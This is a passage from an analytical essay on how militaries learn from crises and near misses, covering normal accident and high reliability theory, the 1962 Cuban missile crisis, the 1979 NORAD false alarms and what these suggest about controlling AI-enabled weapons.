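# What militaries learn from crises, and whether it improves control of AI-enabled weapons

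## What it means for a military to learn from a crisis

Scholars of war and deterrence define a crisis as a period in which leaders or operators face a grave threat, little time and a real chance of war or disaster. Some crises begin with an adversary's decision, as when the Soviet Union shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba in 1962. Others, called operating crises, begin within a force itself, as when a warning computer reports missiles that do not exist or a ship's crew mistakes an airliner for an attacker. A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not. After several such episodes since 1945, armed forces and governments rewrote procedures, retrained crews or set up hotlines. People who study the record disagree about whether these changes improved control of complex weapons, and about how much carries over to weapons and targeting systems that use artificial intelligence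 (AI).

Crises matter because militaries have few other chances to see their systems under real stress. An airline flies every day in the conditions its engineers planned for, while an air-defence battery may wait years for its first enemy missile. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, points out that AI needs many opportunities for training, but war is rare and unpredictable. The computer scientist David Parnas raised a similar problem in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for automated missile defence, and published his reasons. He argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the day it had to work, and that military software became reliable only because people repaired it in the field. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging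 notes covered the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. A missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. If Parnas was right, a force learns a good deal about such a system only when the system first faces a real attack.

### Noticing, diagnosing, changing, keeping

Organisational learning means a lasting change in an organisation's rules, training or equipment that follows from experience. Lessons that only individual officers remember do not count, because the organisation loses them when those officers retire. To learn from a crisis, people in the organisation have to notice the failure, diagnose it, change something, and keep the change. If any of these steps fails, the lesson is lost.

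Problems are easiest to notice where failures are common. Bennett, in a chapter published by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, credits the study of incidents with large safety gains in airlines and anaesthesia, where near misses are frequent and few people intend harm. Bennett considers nuclear use perhaps the hardest disaster to study. At a workshop of the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, Tjerk van der Schaaf explained why many types of near miss never enter even civilian reporting systems. Because a near miss leaves no wreckage, someone has to choose to report it.

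The National Academies observe that when accidents are rare, investigators examine each one in great detail but still struggle to tell a real precursor from a coincidence. The sociologist Charles Perrow describes how this can go wrong in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*. Investigators find that conditions A and B preceded an accident and blame them, without checking the plants that had A and B and ran without trouble. As a result, nobody records or fixes condition C, which may have made the difference.

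A force can also notice a failure, diagnose it at length, and change the wrong things. In 1994 two US fighters shot down two friendly helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather, a case of fratricide (a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces). Perrow, drawing on Scott Snook's book about the shootdown, reports that one sortie in more than a thousand had gone wrong and that the hundreds of remedial steps taken afterwards were largely irrelevant.

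Keeping a change is also hard because people leave. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, found that the crew of a US aircraft carrier turned over almost completely every forty months or so, and that the ship often lost individual improvements before anyone could consolidate them. Good habits can also disappear while the same crew is aboard. A newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, APSF (2003), describes how crew members on a US Navy submarine failed to question their commander, though their jobs required it, and the boat's safety culture collapsed within hours. More often the decay is slow, a process Snook called practical drift. Williams (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, explains that a good safety record makes crews complacent, and they find shortcuts that save effort and do no visible harm. When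 an emergency then requires the close coordination that the written procedure assumed, nobody has practised it.

### Two theories of accidents

Perrow thought that some systems could not be kept safe, even by a well-run organisation that got all four steps right. His normal accident theory grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and it rests on two properties of such systems.

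Interactive complexity means parts of a system affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot directly see. Tight coupling means processes run fast, in a fixed order and with little slack, so trouble in one part spreads before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a teacher falls ill, somebody else can take the class. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and when it fails everyone can see why. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow's chart classes military early warning the same way.

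In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) describes how two of the faults at Three Mile Island combined to cause harm that neither would have caused alone. Someone had left a valve shut on the emergency cooling line, and a repair tag for an unrelated system hung over the control panel light that showed the valve's position. An operator who could see the light would have noticed the shut valve and opened it, and the covered light would not have mattered if the valve had been open. Together, the two faults cut off the emergency water, and the operators took eight minutes to find out.

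A designer might dismiss this pair of faults because they seem unlikely to occur together. Suppose, for illustration, that each fault is present on one day in a hundred. If they are independent, they coincide on one day in ten thousand, which sounds tolerable. But if the same maintenance crew tends to cause both on the same visit, they coincide on closer to one day in a hundred, and the light adds almost no protection. No one can check every combination of parts either, since a plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and over 166 million sets of three. The political scientist Scott Sagan makes the same point about nuclear arsenals in a conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, where he argues that extra safety devices often create hidden failures with a common cause.

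Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent. They also pose a dilemma he could not resolve about who should have control. Tight coupling calls for central control, because only those at the top see the whole system, but complexity calls for local control, because only the people on the spot can make sense of an unusual combination of small faults.

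High reliability theory began with organisations that seemed to escape this dilemma. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied air traffic control, an electricity grid and carrier flight decks, which were dangerous but remarkably free of disaster. Carrier crews retrained almost constantly, so much that the ship looked to the researchers like a huge school. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had to halt flight operations if he saw a danger, and no one punished him for being wrong. The written manuals were "the book of historical errors", a record of what not to do, and crews learned the rest from each other at sea. When the Navy cut one carrier's training period by two weeks to save money, the risk to people and equipment visibly rose.

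Later researchers used such observations to identify general habits of highly reliable organisations. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich summarises these habits in AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019). One is to treat a lack of near misses as a sign that people are not looking hard enough.

The carrier evidence is impressive, but it comes from a setting where learning is unusually easy. A deck crew launches and recovers aircraft repeatedly and sees within seconds whether it did the job properly. A missile-warning crew gets no comparable feedback. *Organizing for Reliability* acknowledges another limit of the research, which examined existing organisations that had all taken many years to reach that level of performance. High reliability therefore seems possible where practice is constant and errors show up quickly, but Perrow's pessimism is more convincing for systems that sit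 idle until a crisis.

### Why near misses teach so little

Sagan tested both theories against the record of US nuclear forces. He found accidents and close calls in formerly classified archives that few people had known about, and concluded that normal accident theory explained them better. Borrie (2014) later used the same reasoning in *A Limit to Safety* to question the belief that nuclear weapons have never come close to use since 1945.

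Sagan argues that organisations learn badly from these events partly because people want to avoid blame. The harm an accident does makes its lessons valuable, but it also makes people anxious to place the fault elsewhere. Perrow adds that operators tend to get the blame. If they erred, the organisation needs only better operators, and its leaders can leave the design alone.

Fear of blame distorts reports of near misses. The people who know most about a near miss write the first account of it, and they are usually the people whose careers it could damage. Secrecy makes matters worse because another base with the same equipment may never hear of the problem, and outside experts cannot check the diagnosis. Most people cleared to read the file belong to the service whose conduct it describes.

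Even when everyone is honest, a military can struggle to learn from near misses because, as Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) note, the same events can be read as luck or as proof of robust defences. Suppose a false alarm at NORAD, the North American air-defence command, ends without a launch. One officer concludes that the safeguards held, while another concludes that the country came within minutes of catastrophe. The sensible test is to ask what stopped the chain of events. If a safeguard did, the first officer has a point. If someone ignored the procedure and used common sense, the safeguards failed. Sagan thought that individual good sense was a large part of why his cases ended safely.

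Accidents at chemical plants give reason to doubt the optimistic reading. Perrow reports that after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. These releases did not become disasters because the wind blew the right way or few people lived nearby, so managers at those plants could truthfully have said that they had never had a disaster.

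All of this can happen even when officers are intelligent and careful. Sagan (1993) concluded in *The Limits of Safety* that the nuclear commands had performed less well than the public believed, but "with more success than we should have reasonably expected". He thought the limits on safety were inherent in organisations.

### Escalation, and weapons that act or advise

Escalation is a rise in the scale or intensity of a conflict. It is deliberate if someone intends it, as when a government bombs an airfield to increase the pressure. It is inadvertent if someone intends the act but does not realize that it will escalate the conflict. An air force might destroy a radar as part of an ordinary bombing campaign, unaware that the enemy relies on it for nuclear warning. Escalation is accidental if nobody intended the act, as when a wiring fault launches a missile. Each type calls for a different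 remedy. Better wiring, for example, will not stop a government that wants to escalate.

Militaries can use software in autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human action once activated, or in decision-support systems, which rank, recommend or summarise for the people who make the decision. Scharre illustrates the autonomous case with two missiles that home in on radars. The American HARM flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew has already picked out. The Harpy circles for over two and a half hours and attacks whatever radar it finds, so a flaw in its targeting could do far more damage. Every copy also shares the flaw. Scharre argues that thousands of identical weapons could therefore make the same mistake on the same day, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do.

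A decision-support system leaves the decision to fire with a person, who can catch the machine's errors, so it is often safer. But people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is called automation bias. In 2003, US Patriot air-defence crews shot down allied aircraft after their screens labelled the aircraft as hostile missiles and left them seconds to decide. A human check adds a great deal of protection if the person's errors are independent of the machine's, but very little if the person simply believes the screen. Automation bias also makes it harder to identify what went wrong afterwards, because an inquiry can always blame the person who pressed the button.

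### Two disputes

Some scholars believe that states learn to control escalation by experiencing it, or at least the threat of it. The nuclear version of this claim, called nuclear learning, is that states grow more careful with nuclear weapons as they experience crises. In *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution*, d'Ambruoso (2021) argues that nuclear crises have sobered everyone involved, that fear of losing control has contained them, and that they push rivals to accommodate each other, leading to hotlines and détentes.

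Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller dispute this in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022). They argue that bureaucracies do not learn as people do, and that it is seldom clear what part nuclear weapons played in a given outcome. A government may also draw the opposite lesson, that nuclear threats work, and a new leader can discard whatever an old one learned. They also caution that a decline in crises between two rivals may not show that they learned restraint, since they may have settled the quarrel that caused the crises.

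The other dispute concerns contingency, or how easily chance or one person's choice could have changed the outcome. Narang and Sagan judge that the newer nuclear states have avoided escalation "largely through luck". Those who trust deterrence reply that the fear of nuclear war is strong enough to restrain very different leaders and countries. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, take a middle position, arguing that luck matters more in some crises than in others. They sort crises by whether anyone would gain from using nuclear weapons first, and by whether leaders can control escalation, meaning that each step up is a conscious choice.

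| | Little to gain from first use | Much to gain from first use |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaders can control escalation** | "Stability-instability": lowest nuclear risk (India and China at Doklam, 2017) | "Staircase": moderate risk, from a deliberate decision (India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999) |
| **Leaders cannot fully control it** | "Brinkmanship": moderate risk, from events slipping out of hand (Cuba, 1962) | "Firestorm": highest risk, from both (a possible US–North Korean crisis) |

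Luck matters to the argument about training because a peaceful outcome is weak evidence that a crisis was managed well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an analyst weighs two explanations for a crisis that ended peacefully: either skilled management had cut the chance of war to 1 percent, or the chance was 20 percent and everyone got lucky. Peace was likely either way, so an analyst who started at even odds should move only to about 55 percent in favour of skill. Ten peaceful outcomes in crises of the same kind would raise the figure to about 89 percent, but there are rarely that many comparable crises. The participants are also unlikely to reason so cautiously. A leader who gambled and survived may well conclude that gambling works, which would make the next crisis more dangerous.

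Militaries can still learn from a crisis whose outcome depended partly on luck. Bell and Macdonald can list conditions that make a crisis easier to control, such as firm command arrangements and reliable channels between the two sides, without being able to predict how any single crisis will end. Equipment faults are even easier to learn from, because a circuit that sent a false warning needs replacing whether or not a war followed. Luck does the most damage to lessons about judgment, because a leader may infer from a peaceful ending that the choices behind it were sound.

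## The Cuban missile crisis of 1962: skill, luck and the lessons drawn

Much of what officials and scholars believe about controlling escalation comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. An American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba on 14 October, and President John F. Kennedy heard about them two days later. Several of his advisers wanted to bomb the missile sites, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to invade as well. Kennedy decided on a naval blockade, partly because it gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to reconsider. On 24 October the US Strategic Air Command moved to DEFCON 2, one step short of readiness for nuclear war. On 26 October Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, and the next day he also asked the United States to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy publicly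 promised not to invade and secretly agreed to remove the Jupiters, and Khrushchev accepted on 28 October.

The first histories, written by Kennedy's aides, described a victory. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) traces how later historians came to see the crisis as a lucky draw and a near catastrophe. New evidence did much to change the view. The White House had estimated that 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet technicians were in Cuba, but there were about 43,000 troops with roughly a hundred tactical nuclear warheads. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, learned of those warheads only in 1992, from a Soviet general at a conference in Havana. Soviet forces might therefore have used nuclear weapons against an American invasion, though nobody can say how likely that was. The historian Sergey Radchenko notes in Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that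 on 22 October the Kremlin seems to have explicitly forbidden its commander in Cuba to use nuclear weapons.

### Events outside the leaders' control

The argument over skill and luck is mostly about 27 October, which White House staff came to call Black Saturday. Four Soviet diesel submarines had left for Cuba on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. American ships found one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges, much weaker than real ones, to signal its crew to surface. The United States had sent its signalling procedure to Moscow a few days earlier, but the sociologist Andreas Glaeser considers it highly unlikely that the submarine commanders received it (*Driving Toward Nuclear War*, 2025).

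The submarine's crew had been under water for days, the batteries were almost flat, and men were fainting in the heat. The National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified records, calls the decision to put nuclear torpedoes on these submarines reckless. If the crew took the American charges for an attack, the Americans had come close to inadvertent escalation.

The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) retells it. In Orlov's account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted that the war might already have started and that "we're gonna blast them now", and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, stopped him.

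American deck logs record the pursuit, the practice charges and the surfacing that evening, so the encounter itself is not in doubt. The evidence for what Savitsky said is much weaker, because it consists of memories made public decades later. The submarine commanders left the incident out of the official report they drafted in December 1962, and the National Security Archive (2022) reports that they tried to suppress the story for almost forty years.

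Arkhipov made his only known public statement about the incident in 1997. He described low-flying aircraft, searchlights and gunfire that shocked and blinded Savitsky when he climbed to the conning tower after the submarine surfaced. Arkhipov said a commander in that position could have dived on instinct and never learned that the planes were firing past him. He did not mention his own part, and he used the word "nuclear" only when referring to a newspaper headline.

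Other submariners said that Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo, but they disagree about when. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine and was not there, said that Savitsky called for it from the conning tower. In his account, a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly, and Arkhipov called him back before anyone passed the order on. Two officers who were on board put the order earlier, while the boat was still submerged. They remembered that Savitsky had the torpedo prepared and then changed his mind, according to Peace News, which draws on Serhii Plokhy's history of the crisis.

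In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, Voorhees (2023) compared nine published accounts and found so many contradictions that he thought nobody deserved the title of the man who saved the world. He also denied that good luck explained the peaceful ending. In an Engelsberg Ideas essay, Radchenko agrees with another historian that the chance of nuclear war from Savitsky's actions was "exceedingly small".

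That may be right, but it still leaves plenty to worry about. For B-59 to start a nuclear war, Savitsky had to insist on firing, his officers had to obey, the torpedo had to work, and Washington had to respond in a way that led to general war. If the odds were one in four for each of the first two steps and one in two for each of the others, which are invented figures, the chance of war would be one in 64, or about 1.6 percent. American planners expected a general war to kill hundreds of millions of people, so even a risk this small amounts to millions of deaths on average. The memories agree well enough to make it likely that Savitsky at least considered using the torpedo, but they are too inconsistent to support any real number for what would have followed.

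The same day, Captain Charles Maultsby flew a U-2 from Alaska towards the North Pole to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights blinded him, he went off course, and he spent about ninety minutes over the Soviet Far East. Soviet fighters took off to shoot him down, and American fighters armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to protect him. In *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the journalist Michael Dobbs (2008) calculates that Strategic Air Command waited an hour and a half before it told McNamara that the plane was in Soviet airspace. "There's always some son of a bitch that doesn't get the word," Kennedy said. Neither he nor his advisers had known that these flights were still going on.

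The evidence for this flight is strong, since Khrushchev complained about it to Kennedy the next day. But the Air Force's official history of Maultsby's unit calls the mission "100 percent successful" and omits his 1,000-mile detour, so an officer who joined the unit later could not have learned about the mistake from that history. Dobbs spent three years asking the Air Force to release information about the flight and received nothing.

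Another American U-2 had already strayed over Soviet territory for more than an hour on 30 August, and nine days later China shot down a Taiwanese one. In response, a small group under McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, judged direct flights over central Cuba too risky and suspended them for five weeks. Missiles reached the island on 9 September, and Morgan notes that a flight might have spotted work at the first launch site as early as the 15th. The government had therefore reacted to two incidents elsewhere by reducing surveillance of Cuba just as missiles were arriving, while flights of the kind that took Maultsby off course continued.

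Soviet forces also shot down a U-2 over eastern Cuba on 27 October, against Khrushchev's orders, and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The Soviet commander in Cuba could not be found, so his deputy approved the shot. The defence minister later called it "too hasty" but punished no one. Historians have little doubt about these facts. Kennedy had said beforehand that he would respond to such an attack by bombing the missile battery, but he refused when several of his advisers pressed him to do it. Both schools can cite the episode, because someone on the Soviet side had lost control while Kennedy had kept it. The attack also seems to have frightened Khrushchev. According to Morgan, it made him more determined to settle, as did a letter in which Fidel Castro urged him to launch a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded.

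Sagan describes another episode in *The Limits of Safety*. On 26 October the Air Force launched an Atlas missile from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California towards a Pacific test range, in a test scheduled before the crisis. Nobody had cancelled it, although crews at the same base were fitting nuclear warheads to other missiles as part of the alert. Sagan worried that a Soviet observer who knew about the warheads could have mistaken the test for the start of an attack. Declassified records leave little doubt that the launch took place, but the danger is more speculative. The Soviet Union had no satellites that could detect a missile launch until the 1970s, and there is no sign that anyone in Moscow was alarmed.

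Some near-miss stories from that week are even less well supported. Veterans have said that a missile crew on Okinawa received a launch order on 28 October, local time, and that a sceptical officer held it back until his superiors withdrew it. Glaeser, who takes the story seriously, concedes that nobody has found a document to support it. It deserves less weight than Maultsby's flight, which both governments knew about at the time.

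### The case for control

Kennedy's aides had obvious reasons to praise his handling of the crisis, but there is a newer version of the argument that does not depend on their word. The historian Sheldon Stern, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, reviews an earlier book by Voorhees, a lawyer, who regards much of the leaders' threatening language as posturing. Neither man thought the dispute worth even a conventional battle. Each had enough personal authority to overrule his advisers and settle at once, and by the last days they were competing to make an offer that the other could not refuse. Stern takes this seriously even though his own books call 27 October the most perilous day in human history. (He also helped Voorhees find a publisher, so he is not quite a disinterested reviewer.)

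The archives support much of this. Dobbs found that Khrushchev ordered the missile ships home because he did not want a fight at sea. He gave the order more than a day before the popular story has the ships meeting the US Navy "eyeball to eyeball" on 24 October and turning back at the last moment. Kennedy was preparing to trade the Jupiters openly if the secret offer failed.

It is less clear that the leaders' caution could have protected them from the actions of their own forces. Voorhees accepts that someone lower in the chain of command might have fired. Kennedy also had bad information. On October 24th he believed his navy was about to intercept ships that were more than 500 miles away, and messages marked "emergency" were reaching American admirals four hours late.

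The crisis may also have made the leaders wiser. Radchenko argues in an Engelsberg Ideas essay that Khrushchev resolved not to take such a risk again. Within a year the two governments had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. American and Soviet troops never again came so close to fighting each other.

Other Soviet officials drew a different lesson. Dobbs quotes a deputy foreign minister who told an American soon after the missiles left, "you will never get away with it again". Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, partly because of Cuba, and his successors built a huge force of intercontinental missiles. They may have concluded both that direct confrontation was too dangerous and that they should never again face it as the weaker side. The first conclusion makes a crisis less likely, but the second led to an arms race that gave both countries far more weapons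 to control.

### The case for luck

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas (2017) argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that people have learned badly from nuclear crises and are overconfident in their ability to manage them. In his view, even if Kennedy and Khrushchev were as careful as their admirers say, the 1962 crisis would not have ended as it did without luck in events they could not control.

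Pelopidas blames this overconfidence on failures of learning. Theorists have extrapolated from how deterrence ought to work, and the documents often do not support their conclusions. Many theorists also assume that nuclear weapons automatically frighten people into caution. If that were so, the danger itself would restrain leaders, and nobody would need to ask what part luck had played. Pelopidas wants scholars to study luck seriously as a cause. He regards overconfidence as a danger in its own right, presumably because a leader who thinks he can manage a nuclear crisis is more willing to start one. By 2017 the last senior participant in the Cuban crisis had died, so future leaders would know it only from what others had written.

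Pelopidas's new evidence comes from unpublished French sources, which he used to trace how people in France experienced the crisis and later reinterpreted it. France had tested its first atomic bomb in 1960. If people automatically learned caution from nuclear danger, the French should have learned it too, since a general war would have reached them. He found instead that some of the sources of overconfidence were especially acute in France. This is a good argument against an automatic effect, but a weaker one against the narrower claim that the people who had to make the decisions learned from making them, because French leaders were mostly observers.

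Historians have used the events of the crisis to argue for the role of luck. In a piece published by George Mason University, Martin Sherwin uses the B-59 incident to argue that the world came nearer to war than either leader realised. The American Scholar places Sherwin and Plokhy on the opposite side of the debate from Voorhees. Plokhy writes that the two leaders avoided nuclear war "after making almost every mistake conceivable".

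A defender of control could use the same events to argue that the crisis was perhaps further from war than it looked. October 1962 brought bad luck as well as good: a pilot got lost, a general was out of reach, and a scheduled missile test coincided with an alert, yet no war came. But each accident may have carried only a small chance of war, as in the calculation for B-59, and a handful of small risks will usually pass without disaster. It would take many more such weeks to tell whether the system was robust or lucky.

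Whether a skilled leader is in office during a crisis can itself be a matter of chance. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, thought that if any of half a dozen ExComm members had been president, "the world would have been very likely plunged in a catastrophic war". He was drafting a book to help his own campaign for president, so he had reason to exaggerate. But recordings of the meetings confirm that several members favoured bombing, and John Kennedy had won the 1960 election by a very small margin. His restraint is evidence of good judgment, but military planners have to ask what would have happened with the same forces and procedures under another president.

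Planners could have anticipated some of what went wrong. Glaeser argues that units change in predictable ways when they leave barracks for the field. Local commanders begin to matter more than distant ones, communications get worse, and soldiers put survival before regulations. Each government still assumes that the other fully controls its forces, so it reads a local officer's decision as a message from the other's leaders. Nobody could have predicted that Maultsby would get lost on 27 October, but before the alert began an officer could have listed every routine flight and missile test near the Soviet Union and cancelled those that might look like an attack.

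People's behaviour is harder to cover with a checklist than flights are. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) counts self-control, along with accidents, among the sources of risk when leaders push a crisis towards nuclear war. Savitsky, for example, had spent days in a hot, failing submarine. His superiors could have foreseen that a captain in that state might act rashly, even if they could not know what he would do.

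### What a peaceful record can prove

No crisis has yet ended in nuclear war, but this could be due to luck as well as control. If ten similarly serious crises each had the same independent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of avoiding it in all ten would be the chance of avoiding it in one, raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of war in each crisis | Chance of surviving all ten |
|---|---|
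| 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 26% | 5% |

Leaders would have fairly good control if the risk were 1 percent per crisis, as in the first row, but would be gambling with civilisation at the second row's 10 percent. Even at 10 percent, they would survive ten crises more than a third of the time. Ten peaceful crises should therefore leave someone who began with no preference between the two figures only about 72 percent confident in the lower one. Someone who began 20 percent confident in the lower figure should still think the higher one more likely. The first person would need about 31 peaceful crises in total to reach 95 percent confidence.

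Even with a 72 percent chance that the optimists are right, averaging the two possibilities by their new weights gives a 3.5 percent chance of war in the next crisis. Most of that comes from the possibility that the pessimists are right. Ten survivals also exclude little, as the bottom row of the table shows. If the risk were 26 percent per crisis, there would still be a one in twenty chance of getting through all ten without war.

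Counting years instead of crises leads to much the same difficulty. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who later turned to nuclear risk, points out that if deterrence had a 1 percent chance of failing each year, a child born today would more likely than not live to see a nuclear war. At that rate, the chance of getting from the first Soviet bomb test in 1949 to 2026 without one would have been about 46 percent. The absence of nuclear war in that period is therefore compatible both with a 1 percent rate and with the rate Hellman would find acceptable, one in a hundred million per year, which is similar to the risk of an extinction-level asteroid.

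This uncertainty should also trouble pessimists. In *How Dangerous?*, the historian Francis Gavin (2020) complains that fear of nuclear weapons has stayed high in the United States while the danger of a thermonuclear war has fallen enormously since 1962. Such fear can do harm, and Gavin connects it to aggressive American policies against the spread of nuclear weapons, including the war in Iraq. He admits that these policies may be why nothing terrible happened, but that this would be hard to prove or disprove.

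He is also sceptical of confident deterrence theory. He thinks nobody really knows why there has never been a thermonuclear war, although more than one prominent scholar has told him that the field already knows everything it needs to know about how deterrence works. He does find evidence of control in the archives, concluding that presidents' decisions on war and peace are almost always carried out. That conclusion fits the large decisions of October 1962, such as the blockade, but it fits the small ones badly, and no president had decided on Maultsby's flight.

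Near misses are worth studying, though poorly documented, because they contain information that a count of peaceful endings leaves out. Such a count treats the day Anderson's U-2 was shot down the same as a quiet day. A historian who knows how the shootdown happened can see that control failed, regardless of how the crisis ended, because an order from Moscow did not restrain a general in Cuba.

### How success misled Kennedy's advisers

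Kennedy seems to have kept a sense of proportion. On the afternoon the crisis ended, an aide told him he was now "ten feet tall" and suggested he step into the border war between China and India. "That will last about a week," Kennedy answered. He had learned from failure to distrust confident advice, first as a naval officer in the Pacific and then at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, when he approved a botched invasion of Cuba by exiles.

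The military historian Eliot Cohen argued in his mid-1980s essay "Why We Should Stop Studying the Cuban Missile Crisis" that success had a worse effect on Kennedy's advisers than on Kennedy himself. McNamara and others, in Cohen's view, believed they had mastered "crisis management" and could run complicated military situations without military advice. They tried the same method in Vietnam. They had used the blockade to signal resolve to Khrushchev, so they increased the bombing of North Vietnam step by step to signal resolve to Hanoi, and President Lyndon Johnson picked targets himself. The North Vietnamese either missed the signals or ignored them, and matched each American escalation with their own.

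Dobbs disagrees with Cohen about whether to keep studying the crisis but accepts most of this argument. He cites Clark Clifford, who succeeded McNamara as defence secretary in 1968 and wrote in his memoirs that the architects of the Vietnam War were "deeply influenced by the lessons of the ...". Having faced down Moscow, they could not imagine that a country as small as North Vietnam would stand up to them.

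Clifford was in a good position to know, but he had turned against the war and was explaining other men's mistakes more than twenty years later. American leaders also had many reasons to fight in Vietnam that were unrelated to Cuba. The evidence that the missile crisis shaped how they fought is stronger than the evidence that it led them into the war.

Secrecy made the wrong lesson easier to draw. Kennedy told only a few advisers about the Jupiter trade and swore them to silence. Johnson, then vice-president, was not among them, so he had reason to think that firmness alone had made Khrushchev retreat. The public did not know about the trade for years. When George W. Bush invoked Kennedy's stand in 2002 to make the case for war with Iraq, he left out that Kennedy had resisted demands for a military strike. But secrecy cannot explain why McNamara, by Cohen's account, came away too sure of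 his own competence. He knew about the trade, the lost plane and the late messages first-hand.

Even accurate lessons from 1962 may also become outdated. Glaeser thinks governments should study what went wrong as soon as a crisis ends, because the organisations involved change quickly and an old diagnosis no longer fits them. Wheeler and Williams, in *Surviving the Unmanageable*, argue that the assumptions behind Cold War crisis management no longer hold now that there are more nuclear rivals and technology is less stable.

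McNamara eventually changed his mind. In the 1980s, well over a decade after leaving the Pentagon, he joined a research project on avoiding nuclear war, where he challenged the whole idea of crisis management (Cold War International History Project, 2024).

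## False missile warnings and the war scare of 1979 to 1983

Kennedy had almost two weeks to settle the Cuban missile crisis. By the late 1970s, a president facing a Soviet missile attack could expect three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and warning of the attack would come through computers. Between November 1979 and June 1980, those computers several times showed Soviet missiles that did not exist. Investigators documented what had gone wrong and what NORAD fixed afterwards, leaving an unusually full record of a military learning from failures in its own equipment.

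The American warning system used satellites to detect the heat of rocket motors and ground radars to track the missiles later. Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, called using two kinds of sensor a fundamental part of the design. NORAD combined the data at its underground centre in Colorado and sent the results to Strategic Air Command (SAC), the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and the Pentagon's backup post. The satellites, and the newest radar that watched for missiles from submarines, also sent their data directly to all four command posts, so a duty officer could compare the computers' conclusions with what the sensors had detected.

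When something looked wrong, the posts discussed it by telephone, and there were three levels of conference.

| Conference | Who took part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior leaders, including the president | 0 |

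Most of the routine conferences followed a physical event, such as a burst of heat that resembled a launch. NORAD also told the senators that its computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year. It could not give an exact number because nobody had kept a record of these errors before June 1980.

One of the four threat assessments began at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard by telephone that a submarine had fired a missile off the Oregon coast. A radar had in fact picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use his last four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning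 System* (1981), Congress's auditors judged that sensors would keep making such mistakes because no designer can foresee every odd object in the sky, but that NORAD could have prevented the alarms that followed.

### A test attack on live screens

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reproduces an account from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defence secretary. On 9 November, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles. Brzezinski asked him to confirm the launch and make sure SAC was getting its planes into the air. Odom called back and said there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski, convinced that the United States had to hit back, did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom told him that other warning systems showed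 no launches.

The "attack" was a scenario NORAD was using to test software, and it had somehow crossed into the live display. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though he was not aboard.

Defence Secretary Harold Brown described in a memo to Carter how officers caught the error. Odom passed the memo up through Brzezinski (Odom 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). Within a minute, staff at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies. The warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display. Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes.

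Other records make the night look less orderly. The headline of a later National Security Archive release says NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles. But NORAD officers told Senator Hart that December that they had thought a false alarm very probable almost from the start. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the two reassuring ones came from officials who had to explain their own failure.

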